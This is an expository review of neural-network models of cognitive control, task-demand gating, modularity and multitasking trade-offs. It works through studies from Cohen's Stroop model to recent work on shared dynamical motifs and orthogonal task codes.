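People read faster than they name colours, but that alone doesn't explain the interference, because showing the colour 400 milliseconds before the word still doesn't disturb reading. It also isn't enough to call reading automatic and colour naming deliberate, because whether colour naming looks automatic depends on the competing task and on practice. In a 1988 experiment, MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call meaningless shapes by colour names. At first the ink colour interfered with naming the shape but not the reverse, so colour naming looked like the automatic process. After 20 days of practice, the shapes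 interfered with naming the colours instead.

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, concluded that automaticity is a matter of degree and depends on practice. They built a network with two pathways, one for ink colours and one for words, which meet at the same output units. Practice strengthens a pathway's connections, and the word pathway is stronger. Two more units, called task-demand units, represent the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word".

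The task-demand units rely on the shape of the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts a unit's total input x into its output. The curve is steep around zero and nearly flat at −4. Every unit in the middle of a pathway has a constant input of about −4, so it hardly responds to other input by default. The pathway's task-demand unit cancels this constant, which moves those units to the steep part of the curve.

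Suppose a red stimulus adds 2 to the input of one middle unit and subtracts 2 from another, as it did before training.

| | First unit | Second unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway in use (starts at 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Other pathway (starts at −4) | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

The same stimulus produces a signal about six and a half times as large in the pathway that the task needs as in the other pathway. The task-demand unit adds to the input instead of multiplying the output, but it acts much like a soft gate. A little of the signal still gets through the other pathway. The word pathway's strong connections turn that small signal into noticeable interference with colour naming, while the colour pathway's weak connections produce almost no interference with word reading, which explains why the Stroop effect runs in only one direction.

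The network learned only from stimuli with a colour or a word, never both. It could still handle conflicting stimuli because the task-demand units controlled pathways that already worked. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing The Stroop Model* notes that the same model, with different labels, has since explained a wide range of other phenomena.

But most of the control in this model comes from its designers. Cohen and colleagues set the task-demand connections by hand and kept them fixed during training. They also assumed that some other system interprets the instructions and turns on the right unit.

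### Learning the rules behind the signal

Rougier, Noelle and colleagues (2005), in *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control*, asked how a network could develop such control units by itself. They added to a network a layer of 30 units modelled on the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain. Damage to this region makes people keep using old rules in card sorting.

The prefrontal layer keeps its pattern of activity from one trial to the next. This pattern is the context signal, and it supports the rest of the network much as the task-demand units do. A separate gating unit controls when the pattern can change. It learns to predict reward in a way based on the brain's dopamine system. An unexpected reward locks the current pattern in place. If an expected reward fails to arrive, the gate releases the pattern and a different one can form.

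The stimuli varied in five dimensions, such as colour, size and shape, each with four values, giving 1,024 possible stimuli. The four tasks were naming a feature, judging whether two stimuli matched, picking the smaller of two values, and picking the larger. Only one dimension mattered at any time, and it stayed the same for 200 trials.

After training on all four tasks, each prefrontal unit represented one dimension across all four of its values. Rougier and colleagues measured this by comparing a unit's outgoing weights with an ideal pattern for each dimension and dividing the best match by the sum of all five matches. A unit connected equally to all the colours and nothing else scores 1, while one connected equally to everything scores 0.2.

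The units became this general because the prefrontal pattern stayed the same over 200 trials in which colour mattered, while the correct answer changed from red to blue to green. The active units therefore strengthened their connections to every colour. Networks without a stable pattern activated different units for each stimulus and tended to memorise particular combinations. Errors also made units less likely to cover two dimensions. After a wrong answer, the gating mechanism briefly suppressed the units that had been active. A unit for both colour and shape supported wrong answers even when colour was the right rule, so it was often suppressed and its connections weakened.

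Training covered only 324 of the 1,024 stimuli. On stimuli that were new to a task, the full network was about 85% accurate, and the other designs made roughly three times as many errors. The memory and its gate needed varied training to be useful. When the full network was trained on two tasks instead of four, with the same stimuli and number of trials, it made more than four times as many errors. With two tasks, the network can use a separate set of prefrontal units for each, but with four it does better to reuse one set.

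Networks with more rule-like units also generalised better. The correlation was 0.97, but it is much weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from only four combinations of design and training. Rougier and colleagues also tested each network repeatedly during training and reported its best result, which somewhat overstates how well every design performs.

Rougier and colleagues then gave the full network a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in which the rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. The intact network adapted quickly because it only had to find another pattern of activity in its existing units, not learn new weights. When they removed up to 40% of the prefrontal units, perseverative errors rose more than other errors, as they do in patients. They also simulated a Stroop task, training one dimension a quarter as often as the others, and found that removing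 30% of the units slowed colour naming.

These ablations show that switching depends on the prefrontal layer, but they don't establish a double dissociation, because Rougier and colleagues did not report an ablation with the opposite effect. The tasks also suited the mechanism well, since each required attention to a single dimension. Rougier and colleagues doubt that such discrete units would help as much with problems like recognising faces, where many features each matter a little. The rules also formed slowly, with the prefrontal connections taking about 140,000 trials to settle, compared with 40,000 for the main hidden layer.

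### Fast gates and slow weights

A simpler network makes it possible to work out mathematically how the gates and the modules shape each other. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, used the model

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x + … + c_P W_P x

where x is the input, each W is a matrix of weights and each c is a single number, the gate for that matrix. Each task is a fixed matrix that the network has to imitate. The tasks come in blocks, but the network receives no cue and no notice that a block has ended. It adjusts both the gates and the weights by gradient descent on its errors.

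Three constraints apply to the gates:

- They are fast. In the main simulations, the time constant was 0.03 for the gates and 1.3 for the weights, so the gates could change about 43 times as quickly.
- They are non-negative, because a penalty discourages values below zero.
- They are bounded, because another penalty pulls their total towards 1. Raising one gate then tends to lower the others.

The second constraint rules out storing two tasks' matrices, A and B, as the mixtures A + B and A − B, because recovering B would require a gate of −½ on A − B. But all three constraints still allow a solution without modules, in which two identical matrices each have a gate of 0.5.

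To see what happens when the task changes, describe each matrix by how much of A and how much of B it contains, so that (1, 0) is pure A. When the task changes from A to B, the network still outputs (1, 0) but should output (0, 1), so the error is (−1, 1). Gradient descent then pushes each gate by the match between its matrix and the error, and each matrix by its gate times the error:

push on c = w · error and push on w = c × error

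Sandbrink and colleagues describe two regimes, which they call flexible and forgetful. The table shows an ideal case of each, leaving out the penalties.

| | Flexible | Forgetful |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices before the change | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Gates before the change | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Push on the gates | −1 and +1 | −1 and −1 |
| Push on the matrices | (−1, 1) and (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) for both |
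| Matrices after adapting | Almost the same | (0, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Gates after adapting | 0 and 1 | About 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the forgetful regime, both gates receive the same update, so they can't select anything. The network has to rewrite its weights instead, which erases what it learned about task A. When task A returns, the network has to relearn it.

In the flexible regime, the gates move in opposite directions and choose the matrix that already fits. The error also pushes the first matrix away from task A, but its gate closes before much damage occurs. If the two halves of the network behave symmetrically, the specialisation that survives during the change is

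s = √(1 − ½(τ_c/τ_w)(1 − g²))

where τ_c and τ_w are the time constants of the gates and weights, and g is the difference between the gates. Halfway through the change, g is 0. With the time constants above, s falls only from 1 to 0.994. If the gates were no faster than the weights, it would fall to 0.71.

A new network starts with small random weights and equal gates, so it has to reach the flexible regime through training. Suppose the first matrix is slightly closer to A. During a block of A, the error raises its gate more than the other's, and the limit on the total lowers the other gate. The first matrix then does more of the learning and becomes a better match for A, while the second changes less and is more available for B. Larger and better-matched matrices also affect their gates more strongly, so the gates change faster as the matrices specialise. In the simulations, the network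 adapted in the early blocks by changing its weights. In later blocks it adapted mainly through its gates, and it adjusted more quickly after each switch between tasks. The comparison network, which had slower gates and no penalties on them, remained forgetful.

Collapse is also self-reinforcing, but in collapse one module's early advantage spreads to every task. Here, a matrix that specialises in task A makes large errors when task B begins, and its gate value falls. The blocks help because they give each matrix time to become the best at one task.

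Longer blocks also increase specialisation. To a first approximation, each block undoes the previous block's effect on specialisation, leaving a smaller effect that grows with the square of the block's length. Doubling the length therefore produces four times as much specialisation per pair of blocks, but half as many pairs fit in the same training time, so the total doubles. This calculation holds only for short blocks early in training, but simulations over a range of lengths also showed more specialisation with longer blocks. Most networks, by contrast, learn several tasks better when the examples are shuffled, so the order of training has to suit the mechanism.

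### How general is the flexible regime?

Sandbrink and colleagues trained a network with three matrices on tasks A, B and C, then on the sums A + B, A + C and B + C. The flexible network learned the sums much faster than the forgetful one by opening the two relevant gates and closing the third. Because it was trained on the sums, this shows rapid adaptation rather than correct performance at the first attempt.

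In another test, the network trained only on tasks that were sums of two of A, B and C, never on any of the three alone. Its matrices still matched the three components, and its gates combined them as needed. Here the modules corresponded to sub-processes that several tasks shared, not to whole tasks. The sums form a connected set, like the ones that Schug and colleagues' theorem requires.

The number of matrices matters less if training includes a penalty on squared weights. With four matrices for two tasks, the network spread each task over several matrices, but adding the penalty made the surplus ones shrink toward zero. With fewer matrices than tasks, the network doesn't have enough capacity to keep every task.

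Gates can also form without being built into the architecture. Sandbrink and colleagues trained an ordinary linear network with two fully connected layers, and applied the fast learning and the penalties only to the second layer. The second layer's weights came to act as gates, and the units in the first layer divided into groups for the two tasks. Different learning speeds across layers can thus be an inductive bias towards modules.

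Most of this evidence comes from linear networks whose tasks had nothing in common. Specialisation declined gradually as Sandbrink and colleagues made the tasks more alike. They also added a gated layer to a classifier that could already recognise handwritten digits, and switched between two ways of labelling the digits. A 3 was labelled 3 in one task and 6 in the other. After the first few switches, the flexible version quickly regained its accuracy each time, while the forgetful version had to relearn the labels. They call this a limited proof of concept because it involved only two tasks and relied on features the network had already learned.

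### Tasks made from two cues

The gates in Sandbrink and colleagues' network had to infer the current task. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) gave their networks explicit cues and tested whether the networks could handle new combinations of cues without forgetting the old ones.

Each task has a sensory cue, which indicates the relevant feature, and a motor cue, which indicates the finger to use. If the cues are "colour" and "index finger" and the stimulus is red, the correct response might be to press left with the index finger. The rule that links red with left is the same for every finger. Four sensory and four motor cues make 16 tasks, but a network that separates choosing the feature from choosing the finger needs only eight components.

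Zhang and colleagues compared three designs. The plain network receives the cues and the stimulus together and passes them through ordinary layers. The other two, which they call attention models, process the cues in a separate stream that feeds into the stimulus stream at two points. In the gating design, the cue signals multiply the stimulus stream's activity at those points. In the concatenation design, the next layer receives the cue signals alongside that activity.

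Suppose the code for a red triangle is (1, 0, 1, 0), with two numbers for colour and two for shape. An ideal gate for colour is (1, 1, 0, 0), and multiplying the two gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which removes the shape. With concatenation, the next layer receives (1, 0, 1, 0) along with the cue, and still has to learn to ignore the shape. The gating network also has to learn its gates, since the layer that produces them receives both cues.

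Zhang and colleagues trained the networks in two stages. They first trained them on some of the tasks and measured generalisation by testing them on new tasks without feedback. They then trained the networks on the new tasks and measured stability by testing them on the original ones. All three designs learned the tasks in each stage almost perfectly, but they differed in generalisation and stability. The averages come from 50 runs per design, selected because they reached over 99% accuracy in training.

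### Richer sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues call a setting richer if the first stage includes a larger share of the possible tasks. The table shows accuracy on the new tasks before the networks had learned them. The ranges for the attention models include both gating and concatenation.

| Setting | Tasks learned first | Plain network | Attention models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues of each kind | 2 of 4 | 24–25% | 23–25% |
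| Three cues, poor | 3 of 9 | 24–25% | 23–25% |
| Three cues, rich | 6 of 9 | 49.20% | 66.33–94.68% |
| Four cues, middle | 8 of 16 | 43.65% | 54.00–81.12% |
| Four cues, rich | 12 of 16 | 65.97% | 76.19–94.97% |

The attention models did much better in the rich settings, but the first two rows show no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues write that attention models generalised better in both poor and rich environments, which those two rows don't support.

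No design succeeded in those settings because each sensory cue always came with the same motor cue. If "colour" always comes with "index finger" and "shape" with "middle finger", a network can choose the finger from the sensory cue and the feature from the motor cue, and still get every training trial right. Given the new task "colour, middle finger", it will then respond to the shape with the index finger. The attention models don't rule out this solution, because nothing in them connects a particular cue to a particular stage. Once "colour" has appeared with two different fingers in training, the mistaken solution no longer fits the training trials.

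Zhang and colleagues counted fewer learnable parameters in the attention models than in the plain ones, so the attention models' advantage in the rich settings is unlikely to come from size.

For stability, the results were as follows.

| Setting | Plain network | Attention models |
|---|---|---|
| Two cues of each kind | 67.76% | Gating 88.50%, concatenation 50.19% |
| Three cues, poor | 54.61% | 59.99–75.69% |
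| Four cues, poor | 57.85% | 64.37–73.22% |
| Four cues, middle | 71.26% | 85.27–93.07% |
| Four cues, rich | 87.93% | 95.64–98.14% |

In the rich setting with three cues, the gating networks retained almost everything, and the concatenation networks also did much better than the plain one. But in the smallest setting, concatenation scored more than 17 points below the plain network, although Zhang and colleagues call the two results comparable. A separate stream for the cues therefore isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and the evidence for gating is stronger than for attention models in general.

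Forgetting was less severe in richer settings for every design. A network that has already learned to treat the feature and the finger separately can do much of a new task with its existing weights, so the second stage needs to change them less.

### Connected sets of tasks

Richer sets of tasks are usually also more connected, so Zhang and colleagues varied the connections while always using 8 of the 16 tasks. They drew each cue as a point and each task as a link between its sensory and motor cues. A set is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of cues. Ignoring differences in labelling, there are 32 possible sets of eight tasks, and 17 of them are connected.

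All the designs did better on two connected sets than on two disconnected ones. Generalisation was 38–43% against 0–16% for the plain network, and 54–88% against 0–65% for the attention models. The scores of 0 probably occurred because two of the four motor cues in one of the disconnected sets were linked to nothing, so the networks had never used those fingers in training. That set lacked components as well as connections, so this comparison exaggerates the importance of connection alone.

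The comparison among the 17 connected sets avoids this problem, because every cue appears in each of them. Generalisation ranged from 35% to 46% for the plain network, from 53% to 73% for concatenation and from 84% to 93% for gating. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely connected each set was by the average number of links on the shortest path between two cues, which ranged from 2 to 2.64. Shorter paths went with better generalisation in three of the four attention models, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.97. The plain networks and the fourth attention model, which used gating, showed no reliable relation, though the gating model may already have been close to its limit. Among connected sets, the design of the network affected generalisation much more than path length did.

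For stability, the plain networks showed the opposite pattern, forgetting more when the tasks were more closely connected (path length and stability correlated at 0.69 and 0.76). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to interference between tasks that share components. The attention models kept at least 90% accuracy on the original tasks in all 17 sets, so a closely connected set helped them learn new tasks without making them forget the old ones.

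### What formed inside the attention networks

To test whether the networks had separated the two cues, Zhang and colleagues changed one cue at a time and measured the cosine similarity between a layer's activity before and after. This is 1 if the pattern keeps its proportions and lower if they change. In the middle and rich settings with four cues, one part of the gating network's cue layer responded mainly to the sensory cue and another part mainly to the motor cue. These parts feed the first and second gates. Later layers hardly responded to a change in either cue. Concatenation networks showed a weaker version of this pattern, while the plain network had no layer that responded to one cue and not the other. In the poor setting, the separation was weak in every design.

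This suggests that the gating networks learned to select a feature first and then a finger, as Zhang and colleagues had hoped. The design did not assign the cues to these stages, so the division came from training. To confirm that the network depends on the two parts separately, researchers would still have to ablate each part and check whether the network then chose the wrong feature or the wrong finger.

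The result for the later layers is even less certain, because the measure compares activity averaged over all the stimuli. Suppose a unit is active whenever the answer is "left". Half the stimuli require "left" when colour matters, and half do when shape matters, so the unit's average stays the same even though many individual answers change. A layer could therefore depend heavily on the sensory cue and still seem insensitive to it.

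The division was nearly the same for connected and disconnected sets of tasks, but performance differed greatly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that richness leads a network to separate its components, and that connection between tasks determines how useful those components are for new tasks. Another possibility is that the measure misses changes that connection causes inside the network.

### What the models leave out

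In *Cognitive Control*, Badre (2024) describes two main features of human control: selecting behaviour to suit the context, and monitoring that behaviour in order to adjust it. The models of Cohen and Zhang cover only selection, since a cue always indicates what to do. Those of Rougier and Sandbrink also adjust to errors, but they detect only that something went wrong and cannot distinguish a rule change from mistaken feedback or a careless error under the right rule.

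People can also start a new task from instructions, for example by playing an unfamiliar card game after hearing the rules, without first making mistakes. None of the four models can use a sentence to set its gates. Zhang's networks come closest to performing a new task immediately, but only for new pairs of familiar cues, and only after thousands of trials on each training task. If a task needs a component that training didn't cover, all four models have to learn that component slowly.

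The models also explain only part of how people switch tasks. Sandbrink and colleagues found that their flexible network, like people in a 2019 study, switched between two tasks more easily with practice. But the network can change tasks only by making errors and receiving the correct answers, which is more like card sorting than the usual switching experiment, where a cue indicates the task. Zhang's networks do receive cues, but they have no memory and therefore no switch cost in the human sense.

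People also decide for themselves when to abandon a task and which goal to pursue next. In these models, the experimenter makes both decisions, through the cue or by changing which answers are correct. Rougier and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account would have to explain how people recombine rules as they go, and how control works with language, emotion and memory for particular events.

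## Does switching between tasks need separate modules or shared ones?

When a gate chooses between modules, each task can have its own modules or share them with other tasks. Sharing lets practice on one task improve another, but separate modules stop the tasks from interfering. The right balance depends partly on whether a network performs its tasks one at a time or simultaneously. In machine learning, "multi-task learning" means training one network on several tasks, even if it performs them one at a time. "Multitasking" here means performing several tasks at once, which is when sharing causes the most interference.

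### Tasks as links between inputs and outputs

The neuroscientists Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues treat each task as a link between one kind of input and one kind of output. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) applies this definition to a simulated drone that flies over an ocean with whales, dolphins and boats. Pairing each of the drone's two inputs with each of its two outputs gives four tasks.

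| | Output: a place in the image | Output: a kind of object |
|---|---|---|
| Input: GPS position | Find that position in the image | Name the object expected there |
| Input: camera image | Find the object in the image | Name the object |

Suppose the network shares as much as possible, with one group of hidden units for the GPS position and one for the image. To find a GPS position in the image, it opens only the GPS group and the place output. If it must also name the object in the image at the same time, it has to open both groups and both outputs. But the image group also connects to the place output, because the network uses that connection to find objects. If the GPS position is on the left (−1) and the object is on the right (+1), the place output receives −1 + 1 = 0, which indicates neither side.

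A network with a separate group for each task avoids this. It opens the group that links GPS to place and the group that links image to object, keeps the other two closed, and gets both answers right. But the network must be larger. With N inputs and K outputs, full sharing needs N groups and full separation needs NK, according to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020). With ten inputs and ten outputs, sharing needs 10 groups and separation needs 100. Separation also slows learning, because each group learns only from its own task, while a shared group learns from every task that uses its input.

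Two tasks interfere directly if they use the same input or output, as word reading and colour naming do in the Stroop task. They interfere indirectly if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. A drone that has learned only to find GPS positions and to name objects in images can do both at once, even with shared groups. If it then learns to name objects from GPS positions, the GPS group starts sending a second answer to the object output, and the drone can no longer do the first two tasks at once.

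The number of tasks a network can perform at once is therefore the size of the largest set in which no two tasks interfere, directly or indirectly. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, tested this on 480 networks, each with 4 to 30 tasks. They worked out which tasks interfered from the similarity of the network's activity on each task alone. The prediction almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks the network could perform together with 90% accuracy. Because they had fixed some connections so that tasks with the same input had to share a code, the experiment confirms that sharing limits how many tasks a network can perform at once, but it doesn't show that training leads to sharing.

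Petri and colleagues calculate that as a system gains inputs and outputs, its largest set of compatible tasks grows in proportion to its size, but the number of compatible tasks in a random selection grows much more slowly. Some of this slow growth may occur simply because no network can perform more tasks than the selection contains. Still, it limits the benefit of a larger system, because the tasks a situation calls for will rarely be the ones that happen to be compatible.

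### A puzzle about typing and speaking

*On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* (Musslick, Saxe and colleagues) uses the theory to explain a 1975 experiment by Shaffer. People learned fairly easily to repeat spoken words aloud while typing a written text, but even after long practice they could hardly ever type spoken words while reading a written text aloud. Both conditions used the ears, eyes, voice and hands, and reading is a standard example of an automatic skill.

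The two conditions look alike in the diagram of inputs and outputs, so explaining the difference between them depends on what happens in between. Repeating speech needs only a code for sounds, and copying text needs only a code for spelling. Taking dictation turns sounds into spelling, and reading aloud turns spelling into sounds, so each task needs both codes, and the two tasks use them for different words. Predicting interference therefore requires knowing a task's sub-processes as well as its inputs and outputs.

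Psychologists have often attributed such limits to a central control mechanism that can handle only one demanding task at a time. Musslick and colleagues argue instead that tasks that share codes would interfere if they ran together, and that control prevents this by letting only one run. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, Cohen compares blaming control for the limit to blaming firemen for fires because they are always at the scene.

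### Learning speed against multitasking

Earlier tests of the trade-off used shallow networks and artificial tasks. Ravi and colleagues tested it with a deeper network that processed the drone's camera images. A cue for each task set gates throughout the network, and the researchers fixed these gates so that the tasks shared all, some or none of their hidden units. Networks with more overlap learned faster but made more errors when they performed two tasks at once. Networks with no overlap still made some errors, so shared hidden units were not the only source of interference. This may be because the gates used a logistic function, which never reaches zero and so lets a little activity through.

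In a second experiment, the gates started open for every task and training could change them. The researchers varied how often the network practised two tasks at once, from never to 90% of the time, with the same examples in every condition. More multitasking practice slowed learning and made the network's activity on different tasks less alike, especially in later layers, which are closer to the outputs, where two answers can interfere with each other. Similarly, the weights into the first hidden layer stayed mostly shared in Shi and colleagues' sparse arithmetic networks.

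Whether multitasking is worth the slower learning depends on the penalty for doing tasks one at a time. When the drone works this way, Ravi and colleagues divide the reward for each task by 1 + c, where c is the penalty. If the drone is 90% accurate doing one task at a time and 75% accurate when multitasking, doing one at a time earns more reward if 0.9/(1 + c) is more than 0.75, which is true when c is below 0.2. But accuracy changes with practice, so a strategy that does badly at first may earn more later.

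An agent that did not know the cost of taking turns estimated the future reward of each strategy from experience. Over 5,000 trials, it chose to take turns less often as the cost rose, and it usually earned nearly as much as the better of the two fixed strategies. It did worse when the two strategies earned similar rewards, because it took longer to choose between them. Adding noise to the inputs seemed to increase the advantage of taking turns. One proposed explanation is that pooling information across tasks is more useful when each example is unreliable.

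Software can also run a separate copy of the shared network for each task. Ravi and colleagues call this inefficient because memory and computation grow with the number of tasks. This is a serious problem for a drone but less so for a data centre, so the trade-off limits artificial networks less strictly than it limits brains.

### What sharing costs when tasks take turns

Doing tasks one at a time doesn't remove all interference between them. Musslick and Cohen (2019) show that sharing units does harm only to the extent that the tasks demand conflicting activity. They also examine how activity that persists after one task can interfere with the next if both need the same units. This interference may account for part of the switch cost in people. In a later review, *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, they add that concentrating harder on one task produces stronger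 activity, which makes it harder to switch to the next.

With practice, tasks that share modules may gradually come to use separate ones. Musslick and Cohen cite studies in which practising two tasks together reduced the interference between them, and a growing difference between the tasks' patterns of brain activity predicted the improvement. They suggest that people begin with shared modules because the immediate reward of learning a task quickly often outweighs the later reward of being able to do it alongside another.

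### Recurrent networks that share their dynamics

Recurrent networks can also share the way their activity develops over time. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, describe these shared patterns of change as dynamical motifs. To find them, they looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same from one moment to the next. A state h is a fixed point if

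h = f(W h + U u + b)

where u is the input, W and U are the weights on the network's own activity and on the input, b is a constant for each unit, and f is the activation function. A fixed point is an attractor if nearby activity moves towards it. The weights don't change between tasks, but the task cue is part of u, so a different cue can move the fixed points or create new ones.

In the task MemoryPro, the network receives a direction as input, stores it after the input disappears, and outputs it when a signal arrives. The network stored the direction in a ring attractor, a circle of fixed points with one point for each direction. During the delay, the ring lay in the null space of the output weights, so it did not affect the output. When the signal came, the ring rotated into a subspace that did affect the output.

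MemoryAnti requires a response in the opposite direction. A network that learned both tasks used the same ring for both, and the tasks differed only in where a stimulus put the network's activity on the ring. A stimulus at 30 degrees put it near the place for 30 degrees in one task and near the place for 210 degrees in MemoryAnti. To check that the ring was the same, the researchers changed the input from one task's cue to the other's in small steps and tracked the fixed points, which moved smoothly without disappearing or jumping. Smooth movement is good evidence for sharing, but a jump would not rule it out, because the fixed points might still move smoothly along a different route between the cues.

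The main experiment covered 15 tasks, based on those of Yang and colleagues. Tasks that stored a direction shared a ring, and two tasks that stored a category shared a pair of attractors, one for each category. A few tasks had steps that no other task needed, and those steps had their own motifs. The same pattern of sharing appeared with different activation functions, starting weights and network sizes. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so the sharing was not due to a shortage of units.

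By contrast, the double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues learned the same operation twice. One likely reason for the difference is that those networks had separate outputs for their two sums. All 15 tasks here used the same inputs and outputs, so the networks could reuse a part without first moving information.

### Shared motifs in separate groups of units

The motifs were shared between tasks but largely separate from one another. In networks with softplus units, each motif depended mainly on a particular cluster of units. The researchers silenced clusters in one network of 128 units.

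| Job of the silenced cluster | Task impaired | Task spared |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a direction | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| First stimulus channel | Integration, channel 1 | Integration, channel 2 |
| Second stimulus channel | Integration, channel 2 | Integration, channel 1 |
| Remembering a category | Category task | Integration, channel 1 |
| Remembering a direction | Integration, channel 1 | Category task |

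The table contains two double dissociations, one between the channels and one between the kinds of memory. Silencing another cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The network still took in the stimulus normally, but its ring no longer rotated far enough to affect the output. Accuracy alone would not have shown which step had failed.

These are modules for sub-processes, each used by several tasks. Similar clusters appeared in networks of many designs, although in tanh networks they did not align with single units. The researchers report these silencing tests for only one network, and they merged neighbouring clusters by hand for the two memory tests. The networks also had non-negative units and a penalty on activity and weights, which Dorrell and colleagues showed can favour separate units, though the researchers write that nothing in training was meant to induce modularity.

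### Learning a new task by changing only its cue

If a network already has the necessary motifs, learning a new task may require only a cue that combines them. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only the connections from a new cue for the MemoryAnti task. A network of 256 units has 256 of these connections, compared with 65,536 recurrent weights. Learning the new task this way cannot harm performance on the old ones, because the weights they use don't change.

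| Earlier training | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Fast |
| One task with reversal and one with memory | About as fast |
| Two tasks without reversal | Slow and variable |
| None | Slow or unsuccessful |

Two well-chosen tasks were thus about as useful as fourteen. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction could sometimes do so when only the new cue was trained, while still reusing the old ring for memory. When the researchers held out each of the 15 tasks in turn, cue training improved performance on nearly all of them faster at first than training a network from scratch. But two tasks that required judging whether stimuli matched never reached the accuracy achieved by training the whole network, and both depended on steps that no other task used.

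Other designs build this kind of reuse into the architecture. One example is MoLaP (Modular Latent Primitives), which the US National Science Foundation helped fund. Its recurrent modules learn useful dynamics before the network learns any particular task, and new tasks then build on them with few extra weights. Its developers report that the resulting skills withstand disturbances better than those learned with other multi-task methods. But the modules' early training uses statistics from the whole set of tasks, so the results don't show how well the modules would work on a task outside that set.

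In *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025), separate modules learn the components of tasks, and a gating network learns how tasks combine them. Given a new task, the system infers which components it uses, which can be much faster than learning them again. The modules are separate from one another so that many tasks can share them.

### Perpendicular codes for conflicting tasks

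Two tasks can require different answers to the same stimulus. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) showed people trees that varied in how leafy and how branchy they were. Whether to plant a tree depended only on its leafiness in one garden and only on its branchiness in the other. The researchers trained networks on a simpler version, in which the answer depended on a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other.

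Let x and y be the two positions, where a positive value means "plant". For a blob at x = 2 and y = −3, a network might keep both numbers in both contexts or suppress the irrelevant one.

| | Code in context A (use x) | Code in context B (use y) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |
| Suppresses the irrelevant one | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |

With the second code, one output that adds the two numbers is right in both contexts, giving 2 in context A and −3 in context B. With the first code, the same output gives −1 both times, which is wrong in context A, so the network needs a more complicated way to read the code. The second code places the two tasks in perpendicular subspaces, so changing the irrelevant feature doesn't affect the answer.

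The size of the starting weights determined which code developed. Networks with large starting weights kept both features and learned up to ten times faster. Those with small starting weights developed perpendicular codes and coped better with noisy inputs. A penalty on squared weights also led to perpendicular codes when the starting weights were large. As in the drone experiments, the network that separated its tasks learned more slowly.

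The networks learned the gates that produced this separation. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives x + 4 in context A and x − 4 in context B, where x ranges from −3 to 3. The unit outputs between 1 and 7 in context A and 0 in context B. The context input works much like the task-demand units in the Stroop network, except that Cohen and colleagues set the connections from those units by hand.

Flesch and colleagues found similar perpendicular patterns in human brain scans, in frontal and parietal regions but not in early visual areas. People with more perpendicular patterns mixed up the two rules less. Single-neuron recordings from one of two monkeys on a comparable task were consistent with the same pattern.

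The networks mostly used separate units for the two tasks. Up to about 60% of their hidden units were active in only one context. Silencing these specialised units reduced accuracy to about 70%, and removing one task's units impaired only that task. Silencing the units active in both contexts did no harm. The human data do not show whether the brain also uses separate neurons or represents both tasks in the same neurons along different directions of activity, because each measurement in a brain scan combines the activity of very many neurons.

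Networks can also perform well without perpendicular codes. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* describes several kinds of network that accurately predicted a sequence of sensory inputs while using highly similar activity for different hidden situations. The activity needed to differ only in the few directions that affected the output.

### Do flexible modules make a flexible network?

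Neuroscientists also measure flexibility by how often parts of the brain move from one group to another. *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks* (Gu, Mattar and colleagues, 2023) applies this measure to a network that had to judge whether each pattern matched the one five steps earlier. The network had 120 hidden units, and some of its weights kept changing during use, which gave it a short-term memory.

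The researchers recorded the units' activity over 2,500 steps and divided the recording into 50 windows. Within each window, they put units with correlated activity into the same group, using a version of the modularity score Q that links each unit to itself in other windows. The flexibility of unit i is the fraction of moves from one window to the next in which it changes group:

fᵢ = changes of group / (L − 1)

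where L is the number of windows. A unit that changes group 7 times in 50 windows scores 7/49, or about 0.14. The network's modular flexibility is the average over all units.

Flexibility and accuracy both rose during training, so they were positively correlated over time. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, whether or not one helps the other, so comparing 120 networks at the same stage of training is more informative. Across these networks, the correlation was positive early in training but turned negative later, so among well-trained networks the more flexible ones tended to be less accurate. Gu and colleagues suggest that changing groups helps a network learn, while good memory in a trained network needs a steadier code.

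Chance may also contribute. Each window has only 50 steps, so even two unrelated units would typically show a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. As training made the units less correlated overall, these chance correlations could have moved more units between groups. Modular flexibility measures how much a network's internal groups change. The network performed the same task throughout, so these results don't show whether a network with a high score switches tasks more easily.

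### When to share and when to separate

A network can switch between tasks without a separate module for each one. When tasks alternate and have steps in common, sharing those steps is usually better, particularly when examples are few or noisy. The 15-task networks shared steps and could still perform each task, and they could then learn some new tasks by changing only a cue. It is more useful to separate the steps from one another, so that the network can use one without disturbing another.

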